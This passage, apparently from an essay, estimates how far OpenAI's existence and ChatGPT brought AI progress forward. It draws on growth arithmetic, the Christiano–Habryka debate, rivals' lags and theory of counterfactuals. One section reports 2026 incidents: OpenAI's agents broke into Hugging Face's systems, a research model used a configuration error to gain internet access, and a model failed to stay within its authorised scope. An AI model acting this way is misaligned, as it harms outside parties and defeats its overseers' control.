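Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year, and in 2025 it put the figure at about fivefold. Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of 2.8-fold a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. In a January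 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, guessed that the gain was about fourfold a year.

For illustration only, suppose that computing power grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, so that effective compute grows 15-fold. If a world without OpenAI is k times behind ours but grows at the same rate g, the delay in years is

D = ln k / ln g.

At 15-fold growth per year, a world that is ten times behind is late by ln 10 / ln 15, or about 0.85 years. A three-year delay would require it to be 15³ = 3,375 times behind, and a seven-year delay about 170 million times.

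Suppose that the alternative world starts level with ours but its effective compute grows only fivefold a year. Three years of our progress then take ln 3,375 / ln 5, or about five years. This kind of delay keeps growing, so ten years of our progress would take nearly seventeen. The OpenAI claim therefore depends on whether OpenAI moved the field ahead once or permanently raised its rate of growth.

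Different growth rates don't change this much:

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Delay if ten times behind | Gap needed for a three-year delay | Time to make three years' progress if growth falls to a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-fold (4 from compute, 2 from algorithms) | 1.1 years | 512 times | 6.4 years |
| 15-fold (5 and 3) | 0.85 years | 3,375 times | 5.0 years |
| 25-fold (5 and 5) | 0.7 years | 15,625 times | 4.6 years |

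A tenfold gap in computation is a reasonable starting point. By the GPT-3 paper's figures, Google's T5 used about a tenth as much computation as GPT-3. If Google had been that far behind in May 2020 and had increased its computation at the usual rate, it would have reached GPT-3's level in roughly a year. A critic who proposes a delay of several years has to argue that Google's computation would have grown more slowly.

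If, without OpenAI, nobody had ever increased spending on a training run, computing power would still have grown about 2.1-fold a year through cheaper chips and longer runs (the fivefold annual growth in computing power divided by the 2.4-fold growth in spending). With threefold annual progress in algorithms, effective compute would have grown more than sixfold a year, so three years of progress would have taken about 4.4 years. Even a freeze on budgets would therefore have to last more than nine years to produce a three-year delay.

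The freeze causes a longer delay if progress in algorithms also depends on spending. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) gives some reason to think that it does. Earlier work had implied that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but the paper's small-scale experiments with the main innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Much of the rest came from the transformer, whose advantage over older designs grows with computation. Laboratories that stayed small would therefore have gained much less from the same ideas. If the freeze reduced algorithmic progress to 1.7-fold a year, three years of progress would take about 6.4 years.

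The same reasoning provides the strongest case for the estimate of three to seven years. Suppose that no laboratory would pay more for a training run than T5's cost, which is about a million dollars at GPT-3's estimated prices. Laboratories then can't train a model at GPT-3's level until the cost of doing so falls tenfold. If computing power per dollar grows 1.4-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold a year, that takes 1.6 years from T5's release in October 2019, so the model arrives about a year after GPT-3 did. If algorithms improve only 1.7-fold a year, the model arrives about two years late. If only chips improve, it arrives more than six years late.

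So a delay of three to seven years is possible only if algorithms improve more slowly than any of these estimates and every well-funded laboratory refuses for years to spend more than about a million dollars on one model. Even a training run costing ten times that would have been a tiny part of Google's research budget, so the critic would have to explain why nobody there could get one approved.

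### Christiano and Habryka on ChatGPT

In early 2023 Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, published a defence of that research. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. Both gave numbers, so it is clear where they disagreed.

Habryka thought that ChatGPT alone had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of investment, mainly by setting off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano called this unreasonable. He thought people had not noticed how good language models were, and would have found out by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He suggested asking how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long, rather than counting the whole sum as new investment.

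Much of the dispute disappeared when Habryka explained that his estimate of total AI investment in 2023, $200 billion to $500 billion, included internal spending by companies such as Google and Microsoft. On that count, $10 billion was only 2 to 5 per cent of the total. Christiano accepted this and guessed that a rise of this size would bring AGI one to two weeks closer, or less than a week if it lasted only a year. Allowing for other effects, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

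The delay formula gives an even shorter time of three to seven days, assuming 15-fold growth and that 2 to 5 per cent more money means 2 to 5 per cent more effective compute. Another participant thought Habryka's total was much too high, since $50 billion at each of four companies would pay for about 55,000 people per company, and suggested about $50 billion for all the major companies together. $10 billion is 20 per cent of that lower total, and the formula then gives about three and a half weeks.

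Habryka's own estimate was 8 to 16 weeks. He expected the money that followed ChatGPT to go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment, and guessed that each dollar would have three to five times the effect. This multiplier raises the delay given by the formula to between one and four weeks. The rest of his estimate has to come from his other reason, a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race. He was more worried about drawing in new competitors than about the date. He thought that Google and Microsoft would be less careful than the existing AGI laboratories, and that regulation would be harder once both were racing.

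### Why shares of the credit don't add up

Christiano's more general objection to Habryka's figure was that people could make similar claims for the existence of OpenAI, decisions by Google's leaders, Microsoft's willingness to invest, the effectiveness of transformers, PaLM and the release of GPT-3. He argued that these causes can't each explain most of the variation in AI investment, because their shares have to add up to 100 per cent.

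He later corrected himself in Habryka's favour. The variances of independent causes add up to the total variance, but the sizes of their effects don't add up that way. Suppose investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, so its variance is 100² = 10,000 in squared billions. A hundred independent causes that each move investment by $10 billion contribute 10² = 100 apiece, for a total of 10,000, so each explains only 1 per cent of the variance. ChatGPT could therefore have had a $10 billion effect and still left most of the variance to other causes.

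The correction helps modest claims like Habryka's more than sweeping ones. If OpenAI explains 80 per cent of the variance in AI investment, causes independent of it can explain only the remaining 20. But the causes on Christiano's list are not really independent. OpenAI built ChatGPT on a transformer and trained it on Microsoft's computers, and the project might have failed without either. Each could then be necessary for the whole effect, so a critic can't calculate what would happen without OpenAI by subtracting its share.

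### Would other companies have adopted RLHF?

The two also disagreed about how much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF. Habryka attributed at least half of its impact to the technique. He thought the biggest problem with earlier chatbots was stopping them from saying embarrassing things, and that RLHF gave developers finer control than the main alternative, supervised training, in which a model imitates examples of good answers. Christiano thought supervised training on good conversations would have worked nearly as well. He attributed ChatGPT's success to a stronger underlying model, easier public access and people's ignorance of what language models could already do.

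The best comparison was between text-davinci-002, which OpenAI trained with supervised methods, and text-davinci-003, which it trained with RLHF. Christiano had seen tests that showed real but modest improvements. Another participant had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT plainly better on the day of its release. Both observations can be right, because average quality on ordinary tasks doesn't reliably predict how a chatbot behaves when thousands of people try to provoke it. OpenAI may also have changed more than the training method between the two models.

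Habryka found new evidence in February 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, began insulting and threatening users. An outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka concluded that RLHF made the difference between a viable product and an unviable one. One reply was that Microsoft had just done the supervised training badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not. Nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained it.

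Even if ChatGPT needed RLHF, another company might have developed it. Christiano pointed to John Schulman, who had moved from reinforcement learning to language models after GPT-3, and expected him to have tried RLHF or something equally good. Habryka was not convinced, because Schulman cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had persuaded him that it would speed up commercial AI. Habryka wanted examples of RLHF at companies that Christiano and his colleagues had not influenced. The only other capabilities laboratory he counted was Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI.

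He overlooked DeepMind, which had described Sparrow two months before ChatGPT came out. But Sparrow is only partly independent evidence. DeepMind researchers had worked with Christiano on the 2017 paper that applied learning from human preferences to deep networks, and Geoffrey Irving, a senior member of the Sparrow team, had worked on human feedback at OpenAI. Sparrow is evidence that another lab could build such a system in 2022, but not that anyone would have done so if safety researchers had never developed the method.

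A third participant argued that Christiano's work on RLHF either made no difference, because others would have developed it anyway, or did harm by making AI more capable. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, or differently, matters a great deal and is the main effect of most work in science and engineering. Merton's research supports him on this. If someone else would eventually make almost every discovery, a discoverer's effect is to make it happen sooner, and the critic still has to estimate how much sooner.

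### Anthropic and the question of compounding

In the 2023 debate that produced the two theories of investment, a commenter guessed that Anthropic's existence had brought AGI three to five months closer in the previous nine months. The commenter thought that only OpenAI and Anthropic were near the frontier and that Google had not been a serious competitor over those months. Without Anthropic, they argued, OpenAI would probably have released ChatGPT and GPT-4 later.

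The participant who had set out the two theories accepted that competition has some effect, but thought it was a big leap to conclude that releasing a product earlier would bring transformative AI forward by the same amount. Established companies already had enough money to work at nearly full speed between ChatGPT and GPT-4. An earlier ChatGPT also attracted policymakers' attention earlier, and if regulation responds mainly to public excitement, this earlier attention could offset some of the acceleration.

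The commenter replied that three to five months was, if anything, too low, because the effects compound. More investment brings in more talent and computing power, and better AI helps researchers build the next system. The other participant could not see why. If all of these things were going to happen anyway and each happens three months early, the final result is also three months early. Compounding produces a larger delay only if the earlier release makes later progress faster, not just earlier. This is again the difference between a higher level and a higher growth rate, although neither participant used those terms.

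The last column shows how far behind the alternative world's effective compute would have to be if growth continued at 15-fold a year, an illustrative rate that allows the estimates to be compared.

| Who made the estimate | Change to the past | Delay | Gap required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | OpenAI does not release ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 1.05 to 1.2 times |
| Habryka | OpenAI does not release ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks | 1.5 to 2.3 times |
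| Commenter on Anthropic | Nobody founds Anthropic | 3–5 months | 2 to 3 times |
| Commenter on OpenAI | OpenAI declines to scale GPT-2 or invest in RLHF | 3–7 years, to a ChatGPT equivalent | 3,375 to 170 million times |

The estimates differ partly because they assume different changes to the past. But Christiano and Habryka were discussing the same change, and their estimates still differed by a factor of four to eight. They disagreed about how useful the extra money would be, and Habryka included an unlikely but very large effect. A 5 per cent chance of a two-year acceleration adds about five weeks to an average, more than the whole of Christiano's range.

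Christiano traced their disagreement to a deeper one about how technologies develop. He tended to think fundamentals decide this, while Habryka saw more chance in it. He also found Habryka's explanations implausible for other technologies, though he didn't say which. Someone who trusts fundamentals, unlike someone who trusts chance, will expect growth to return to its usual rate soon after OpenAI disappears, so a person's general view of technology largely determines their answer.

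## Testing the theory on events that did happen

Projectability requires that the generalisation behind a counterfactual also predict other cases that people can observe. We can't settle whether technology depends on fundamentals or on chance from ChatGPT alone, because it is the case in dispute, but either view should have consequences elsewhere. If single laboratories are decisive, for example, rivals should have struggled to match GPT-4, and progress should slow when the leading laboratory holds back.

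### Lawlike and accidental generalisations

Goodman wanted to know why only some generalisations can be extended to new cases. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity is a reason to expect the next piece to conduct it, but finding that one man in a room is a third son is no reason to think the man beside him is one. Even if every man in the room happened to be a third son, nobody would conclude that you would have been one too if you had walked in.

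Tetlock and Belkin's work offers one test for alternative histories, which is whether the theory behind them also holds for events that did happen. In a passage that Levy quotes, they warn that counterfactuals without testable implications leave us "marooned in hypothetical worlds of our own subjective making". Levy takes this to rule out any theory built solely for the case at hand. He trusts a theory more when it passes more tests, and more varied ones.

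The theory that OpenAI's founders were unusually bold is the kind Levy rules out if the only evidence of their boldness is that they built GPT-3. It fits that event but has no consequences for any other. The theory that companies rarely pay for an expensive experiment until somebody has shown that it works also explains why GPT-3 didn't come from Google. But it applies to Baidu and to every costly AI project since, so those cases could show it to be false.

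In *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, Virmajoki points out two difficulties in deciding which counterfactuals to trust. One way to define an accidental generalisation is that it would have failed under different conditions. For example, Virmajoki owns only Adidas shirts, but a gift from a Nike shop would have changed that. This definition is itself a counterfactual, so using it to judge other counterfactuals is circular. Testing a theory's predictions avoids that problem, but a failed prediction doesn't reveal which assumption was wrong. Newton's theory gave the wrong orbit for Uranus because nobody knew about Neptune, not because of a fault in the theory. Similarly, if a company takes two years to match a rival's model, it may have been unable to go faster, or it may not have cared much about catching up.

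### What to expect if OpenAI was decisive

The claim that OpenAI was decisive can mean that hardly anyone else could have built GPT-3, or that hardly anyone else would have tried so early. The LessWrong commenter who guessed at three to seven years combined the two. A defender of OpenAI may reject both and say that others were about to do the same thing.

| What to look for | Hardly anyone else could | Hardly anyone else would have tried | Others were about to |
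|---|---|---|---|
| Time before rivals match an announced result | Years | Months | Months |
| Rivals get there before any announcement | Almost never | Rarely | Often |
| Laboratories with no ties to the leader match it | No | Yes, after seeing it | Yes |
| The leader holds back | The best available models stop improving | Rivals improve known methods but try fewer new ones | A rival takes the lead |
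| Senior staff leave | The lead goes with them, if the skill was theirs | Their next employer makes the next early bet | Little changes |

Events after the leader announces a result are likely to look much the same whether hardly anyone else would have tried to achieve it or others were about to try. The best way to tell which is true is to check whether rivals achieved the result before they heard about the leader's success.

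### How long rivals took to match GPT-3

Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022) is the most detailed study of what followed GPT-3. It covers nine models, seven of which he counted as GPT-3-like because they resembled GPT-3 in design and purpose and were about as capable or more so.

DeepMind produced the first model better than GPT-3, Gopher, in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published the paper about four months earlier, which would make the gap nearer eleven months. Meta took 23 months to publish OPT-175B, the first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3. The volunteers at EleutherAI had been trying since 2020 and still hadn't replicated it when Cottier finished his study.

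Gopher is strong evidence against the theory that hardly anyone else could have built GPT-3. According to Rethink Priorities, DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power, but were held back because they didn't appreciate how useful such models were or how predictably they improved with size. Meta's 23-month delay is weaker evidence for the theory, because Meta might have gone faster if it had cared more. Waiting also saved it a lot of money. Rethink Priorities estimates that the final training run cost about $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B, a difference partly due to better chips.

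Cottier was 85 per cent confident, however, that every publicly known GPT-3-like model from those two years came from a machine-learning company with more than $10 million, sometimes working with a university or a state body. The main obstacle to building one was getting enough computing power, followed by finding experienced staff.

Rethink Priorities' findings about motives give the critic more support. Publicity about GPT-3's abilities did more than anything else to speed up the later projects, and there was little sign that anyone had made the same discovery independently. We would expect this if others were able to build GPT-3 but would not have tried so early.

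### GPT-4, o1 and shorter leads

The best measure for later years is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 tests into one score. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led it for 352 days, from 14 March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023 and claimed that it beat GPT-4 on most standard tests, but the public couldn't use it until February. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so it had the model for about eighteen months before anyone released one that scored higher.

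No model has led for nearly as long since. Epoch AI counted 17 further leaders up to June 2026, with a median time at the top of about seven weeks. That median understates how long a company usually stays ahead, partly because Epoch AI counts any higher score as a new leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error. OpenAI also sometimes overtook itself, so the lead passed between companies fewer than 17 times, although The Decoder, a news site, describes it as changing hands 17 times. OpenAI's o1-mini model led for 96 days from September 2024, and the full version of o1 then led for another 98, which kept OpenAI ahead for 194 days, until Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025.

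On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a new kind of model trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, released its R1 model 130 days later and reported results close to o1's in mathematics and programming. This is further evidence against the idea that only the leader can make such advances.

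### Outsiders and former employees

DeepSeek is an especially useful case because it had no known ties to OpenAI through staff or investors. However, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models, which would be another kind of tie.

Chinese companies as a group have followed the leaders without overtaking them. According to Epoch AI, their models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months, and every model to lead Epoch's index in that time was American. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max scored 153.2 in May 2026, just below the 153.4 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored six months earlier.

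Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are about as close. Epoch AI put their average lag behind closed models at four months in the first five months of 2026. It counts an open model as having caught up once the older closed model is no longer significantly better. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the lag is six months. Both figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies don't always release their best systems.

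These lags support the prediction that laboratories without ties to the leader can match it. But if laboratories were fully interchangeable, the outsiders should sometimes have led. They have only followed, which fits the theory that few organisations will try something expensive first. American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China could also explain this, and these figures don't distinguish between the two explanations.

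The evidence about departing staff is mixed. The former OpenAI employees at Anthropic built the model that ended GPT-4's lead, as we'd expect if skill or conviction moves with people, but OpenAI built GPT-4 after they had left. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 to found Safe Superintelligence, which had released nothing a year later, while OpenAI regained the lead with o1. Noam Shazeer returned to Google in August 2024, seven months before it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, though hundreds of other people also worked on that model. These cases support the prediction that people who leave can build a second leading laboratory, but contradict the stronger prediction that a laboratory loses its ability when its best-known researchers go.

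Without OpenAI, Google would probably have kept Sutskever and Amodei. Anthropic's success suggests that Amodei and his colleagues could have done similar work elsewhere, at least if their employer had let them spend the money it required.

### When OpenAI held back in 2026

Levy advises analysts to use any real case that closely resembles the world they are imagining. No real case very closely resembles a world without OpenAI, but OpenAI stopped some of its most important work twice in 2026.

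The first pause followed an attack in July, in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios (August 2026), in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, reported that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI (September 2026), in *Path to Astra*, says that it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Six days later, on 3 September, OpenAI published *GPT-6 Astra*, which introduced what it called the world's most intelligent model.

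In the second, broader pause, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed training on 1 October after tightening its security, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying the pause lasted 11 days. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) reported that OpenAI also dropped its plan for an October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

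Rivals kept releasing models after the pause began. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into the pause (Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*). Google followed on 30 September with Gemini 4 Argon, though with restricted access at first (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*). On 7 September, the testing company Artificial Analysis had published *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3*, in which GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 shared the lead at 53 points. By the end of the month, its page on Opus 5.5 listed that model at 58.

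By late November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reported that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 still led the Artificial Analysis ranking when Fable ran at its maximum setting, and that the top models tied at 62 when it ran one setting lower.

The best available models kept improving while OpenAI held back, which contradicts the prediction that progress stops without the leader, at least for 2026. But this doesn't show that rivals sped up to fill a gap, because Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 only two days after the pause began and must have trained it beforehand. The eleven-day pause was also much shorter than the usual seven weeks between leading models, so even a decisive laboratory could stop for that long without a visible effect. OpenAI also wasn't the only laboratory holding back, since Anthropic said in *Improving our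 alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused some of its own riskier training for several weeks.

A cleaner test would need laboratories to stop for reasons unrelated to their progress. Levy cites a test of this kind for political leaders, in which the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken compared successful assassination attempts with failed ones. Whether a bullet kills its target is largely luck, so later differences between the two groups of countries are probably due to the leader's death. Successful attempts affected the likelihood of war and of institutional change, which is strong evidence that individual leaders matter. OpenAI paused because its models had become hard to contain, which is more likely to happen to a laboratory near the front, so its pauses were not luck.

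### What an announcement gives away

During the pauses, OpenAI's rivals could still use everything they had already learned from it. The same problem affects nearly all the lags above, because once a laboratory announces that something works, others no longer have to decide whether it is worth trying.

Suppose rivals would take I months to reach a result on their own and R months to copy it after an announcement. The lag that people observe is whichever is shorter:

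L = min(I, R).

When a laboratory matches a rival's model in response to an announcement, the lag is only a minimum for how long it would have taken by itself. If DeepMind needed seven months to respond to GPT-3, we would observe a seven-month lag whether it would otherwise have taken eight months or eight years. A short lag therefore doesn't show that the first laboratory was replaceable, though people often cite it as evidence. The exception is when an announcement slows rivals down, as Merton thought it often did in science. Companies have less reason to slow down, because they can still make money from a kind of model that a rival invented.

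The table orders the cases by how much the leader had disclosed, starting with the least.

| Achievement | What outsiders knew | Who matched it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT's training method (June 2018) | Nothing | The makers of ULMFiT and ELMo | Four to five months earlier |
| ChatGPT (November 2022) | Nothing about ChatGPT, but OpenAI had published GPT-3 and its work on human feedback | Google and Anthropic, with unreleased chatbots | Earlier |
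| Gopher (December 2020) | Nothing about Gopher, but OpenAI had published GPT-3 | Microsoft and Nvidia, in size | 10 months later |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Its abilities, but not its size, data or training method | Anthropic | 352 days later |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | Its abilities and the outline of the method | DeepSeek | 130 days later |
| GPT-2 (February 2019) | The design and a small version | Two recent graduates of Brown University | 6 months later |
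| GPT-3 (May 2020) | The design, size, data and results | DeepMind | 7 months later |

More disclosure doesn't reliably go with a shorter lag. DeepSeek matched o1-preview faster than DeepMind matched GPT-3, although OpenAI had revealed much less about how o1-preview worked. By 2024 there were also more laboratories with more money, which could have shortened the lag by itself. GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1-preview are too few cases to separate the effect of disclosure from the effect of this growth, because by Fearon's count, three cases minus two explanatory variables minus one leaves zero degrees of freedom.

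The achievements that others reached without being told about them are more informative. GPT's training method, one of these, was cheap to try. Microsoft and Nvidia announced a model with 530 billion parameters in October 2021, when DeepMind was still keeping Gopher secret, so they can't have been responding to it. But they had read about GPT-3, and so had the people who built the early chatbots at Google and Anthropic. The record supports independent discovery for ideas that are cheap to try and for later steps in a direction somebody has already taken, but it contains no case in which a rival independently matched a step as expensive and uncertain as GPT-3.

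In an estimate for Rethink Priorities, Cottier thinks that if OpenAI had not published the relevant papers, somebody else would have discovered either a model as capable as GPT-3 or the scaling laws behind it in about six months, with a 90 per cent range of one to 18 months. Six months seems too short for the model, because DeepMind needed seven even with the GPT-3 paper to read. It is more believable for the scaling laws, which cost far less to find, but as with Baidu, finding them need not have led to a large model. The estimate still counts against the critic, because even 18 months is only half the shortest delay in the LessWrong estimate.

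### From the field of 2026 back to the field of 2019

A critic could accept that laboratories are replaceable now and still maintain that OpenAI was decisive in 2019. But unless the critic can explain why things changed, "decisive until 2020 and replaceable afterwards" looks as contrived as Goodman's term "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and first examined before some future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but it would be unreasonable to expect emeralds first examined after that date to be blue.

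A good explanation is that more companies became competitive. In the eleven months after GPT-4's release, no other company's model scored higher on the index. By Epoch AI's scores, at least six other companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai) passed GPT-5 within ten months of its release in August 2025, some only narrowly. The Decoder notes that GPT-4's long lead could mean that the model was exceptional or that competition has increased since. Either way, the seven-week leads of recent years are a poor guide to how soon anyone would have replaced OpenAI in 2019.

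Copying was already quick in August 2019, when two Brown graduates reproduced GPT-2 using about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing. But the willingness to go first may not carry over, since it depends on how many organisations could afford the attempt and how likely each was to make it.

A rough calculation shows how little the record reveals about how soon another company would have tried to build something like GPT-3. Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Baidu could all have paid for such a model between December 2017, when Baidu published its measurements, and May 2020, but none did. That is about ten company-years without an attempt. If each company had a 5 per cent chance of trying in any year, this would be unsurprising (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), and the average wait for one of the four to try would be 1 / (1 − 0.95⁴), or about 5.4 years. If the chance was 26 per cent, it would be unlikely but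 possible (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05), and the average wait would be only about 1.4 years.

The first wait falls inside the critic's range of three to seven years, and the second is well below it. There are reasons to lean towards the shorter wait, since training got cheaper every year and, without OpenAI, Google would have had more staff who believed in scale. If Google's 600-billion-parameter translation system counts as an attempt, then at least one was made in those ten years, and a chance as low as 5 per cent is harder to defend.

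## Long causal chains and histories that return to their course

Without OpenAI, another company might have taken one to five years to try building something like GPT-3. But the OpenAI claim is about AGI, and a great deal has to happen between GPT-3 and AGI. At each further step, the alternative history could develop in a way the critic doesn't expect, or return to the course of our own.

### Why confidence falls with distance

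Under Fearon's rule about closeness in time, analysts should judge a counterfactual only if they understand the causes involved, and only over a span of time and space small enough that those causes don't begin to interact. In Lebow's summary, the change should be likely to bring about the intended outcome "and little else".

Fearon illustrated this with a cellular automaton, a set of cells that a computer switches on or off in steps. A fixed rule decides each cell's next state from its own state and those of its neighbours. In a single row where each cell depends on itself and the two cells beside it, changing one cell can affect at most three cells after one step, five after two and 21 after ten. Anyone who knows the rule can work out the first step or two by hand. After a hundred steps up to 201 cells may differ, and for many rules the only way to find out which ones is to run the sequence.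 As Levy points out, even Fearon's simple system was regular in the short term and irregular in the long term, and societies are far more complex. Historians also don't know the rule and can't run the sequence again.

The claim "If OpenAI had held back ChatGPT, Google would have opened Bard to the public later" comes close to meeting Fearon's standard. It covers a few months and relies mainly on one cause, Google's reaction to a competitor. The claim "If nobody had founded OpenAI, AGI would arrive years later" covers well over a decade, during which money, talent, chips and regulation all affect one another, so a strict reader of Fearon would refuse to judge it.

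However, Levy mentions in a footnote that some trends, such as the value of the whole stock market, are easier to predict over the long term than the short term. Short-term accidents partly cancel out, while the underlying growth continues. If AI progress is like that, the date of AGI might depend less on OpenAI than the date of the first popular chatbot does. But the critic disputes this view that fundamentals decide how technology develops.

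### From Mozart to the Holocaust

A deliberately far-fetched example from Lebow shows most clearly how a long causal chain makes a counterfactual less plausible. Suppose Mozart had lived to 65. He might have developed a new style that gave composers, writers and artists an alternative to romanticism. With romanticism weaker, the political ideas of the Enlightenment would have lasted longer and nationalism would have been milder. Germany and Austria-Hungary would then have developed differently, and there would have been no First World War, no Hitler and no Holocaust.

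Lebow counts at least five steps before the detailed politics even begin: Mozart survives, he invents the style, others adopt it, romanticism loses ground, and the change in art affects politics. If each step has a 50 per cent chance given the ones before it, the whole chain has a chance of 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. Eight steps leave about 0.4 per cent. (Lebow prints .003, but 0.5⁸ is 0.0039.)

The OpenAI claim has better links than that, but it still has several. A critic might need all of these to be true:

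1. Nobody founds a similar laboratory soon afterwards.
2. Google waits several years before building a model like GPT-3.
3. Investors stay away until somebody builds one.
4. Companies that start late don't catch up.
5. Nothing else, such as an unrelated discovery, determines the date of AGI instead.

If each of five steps in a causal chain has an 80 per cent chance given the steps before it, the whole chain has a 33 per cent chance, so a critic can be confident of every step and still probably be wrong about the result. At 90 per cent each, the chain has a 59 per cent chance.

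This calculation is easy to misuse because it gives the chance of only one route to a delay. AGI could also come late for a reason not on the list, such as OpenAI's would-be founders having joined Google and quarrelled with its management. One step may also be evidence for another. If Google were timid in 2020, that would be some reason to think investors would have been timid too, so the third step could be much more likely given the second than on its own.

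Lebow therefore asks analysts to say whether they are predicting one specific world, a group of worlds that have something in common, or any world other than ours. A prediction of one specific world, such as "AGI arrives five years late, from Google", is almost certainly false. A prediction of any world other than ours, such as "AGI arrives on a different date", is almost certainly true but gives no grounds for blaming OpenAI. A verdict of backfire requires a prediction about a group of worlds, such as "AGI arrives at least three years late", whose probability is the sum of the probabilities of the many different routes to it.

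### What a strict limit would rule out

Lebow thought Fearon's rule unworkable and cited the political scientist Steven Weber in support. Weber argued that the rule rewards analysts for doing what is psychologically comfortable, which is to vary only the causes they think they already understand and stay near the edges of existing theories. He also argued that the rule assumes analysts know what a minimal change would do, and that if they knew this, they would no longer need counterfactuals.

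Lebow adds that a change powerful enough to test a theory will almost always have several consequences. He suspects that no counterfactual can test something important while altering only one small thing.

Fearon's fallback for such cases was that even if nobody can show that x caused y, it may be possible to show that without x, something other than y would have happened. Lebow used this strategy against theories that explain great changes in the international system by structure alone. He argued that small events could have prevented those changes, so structural theories can at best identify when such a change is possible. A critic could similarly argue that without OpenAI, the AI boom of 2022 would not have happened when and how it did. That is quite believable and counts against anyone who says the boom was bound to start that winter, but it doesn't show whether AGI would come any later.

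Weber and Lebow are right that the long-range questions are often the ones people care about. Nobody would call the founding of OpenAI a mistake just because it brought Bard forward by a few months. But the importance of these questions doesn't make them easier to answer. Levy's compromise, which allows long chains but with less certainty about the later links, seems the most sensible. A critic should therefore be less sure that AGI would have been delayed than that ChatGPT would have been, unless they can explain why the later steps are predictable.

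### Improbable alternatives and an equally improbable past

Lebow warns that the low probability of any one alternative history doesn't make the actual course inevitable, because the actual course was improbable too. So even if multiplying the probabilities makes every detailed history with a late AGI improbable, a defender of OpenAI can't conclude that AGI was sure to come on schedule anyway.

His own example begins in 1572, when the Duke of Alba fell ill while commanding the Spanish siege of Haarlem. His inexperienced son took over and rejected the town's offer to surrender on terms, which prolonged the Dutch revolt. Philip II of Spain and his nephew, the Duke of Parma, convinced themselves that the Dutch were holding out only because England was helping them, and decided to deal with England directly. The Armada followed, and the historian Geoffrey Parker suggests that its defeat opened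 North America to settlers from northern Europe and made the United States possible.

Nobody in 1572 would have given that sequence more than a tiny chance, but it happened, if Parker is right. OpenAI's rise was also a long sequence of events that could have gone otherwise, and Musk had put its chance of being relevant at zero. The defender needs to compare all the histories in which AGI arrives at about the same time with all those in which it arrives much later. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in one story to argue against the other side doesn't make that comparison.

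### Streetcars

The defender can look for events that would have brought history back to its course. Levy describes situations like a powder keg, in which an explosion needs both the powder and a spark. If one spark doesn't come, the analyst has to ask whether another would have.

In February 1965 the Vietcong attacked an American base at Pleiku, and many accounts treat the attack as an important cause of American escalation in Vietnam. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, disagreed, and Levy quotes his remark that "Pleikus are like streetcars". Bundy explained that if you miss one, another will be along soon. Levy adds that the next incident need not have happened by chance, since the Vietcong might have attacked another base, or the United States might have provoked an incident that let it escalate and blame the other side.

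Levy bases his argument with Lebow about 1914 on that second possibility, in which people deliberately bring about what an accident failed to produce. Lebow thinks that if Franz Ferdinand had lived, Europe could have become safer within three years. Russia was growing stronger, so by 1917 the German army would have had to give up the Schlieffen Plan, its plan to defeat France before Russia could fully mobilise. A more defensive Germany would have had less reason to strike first in a crisis.

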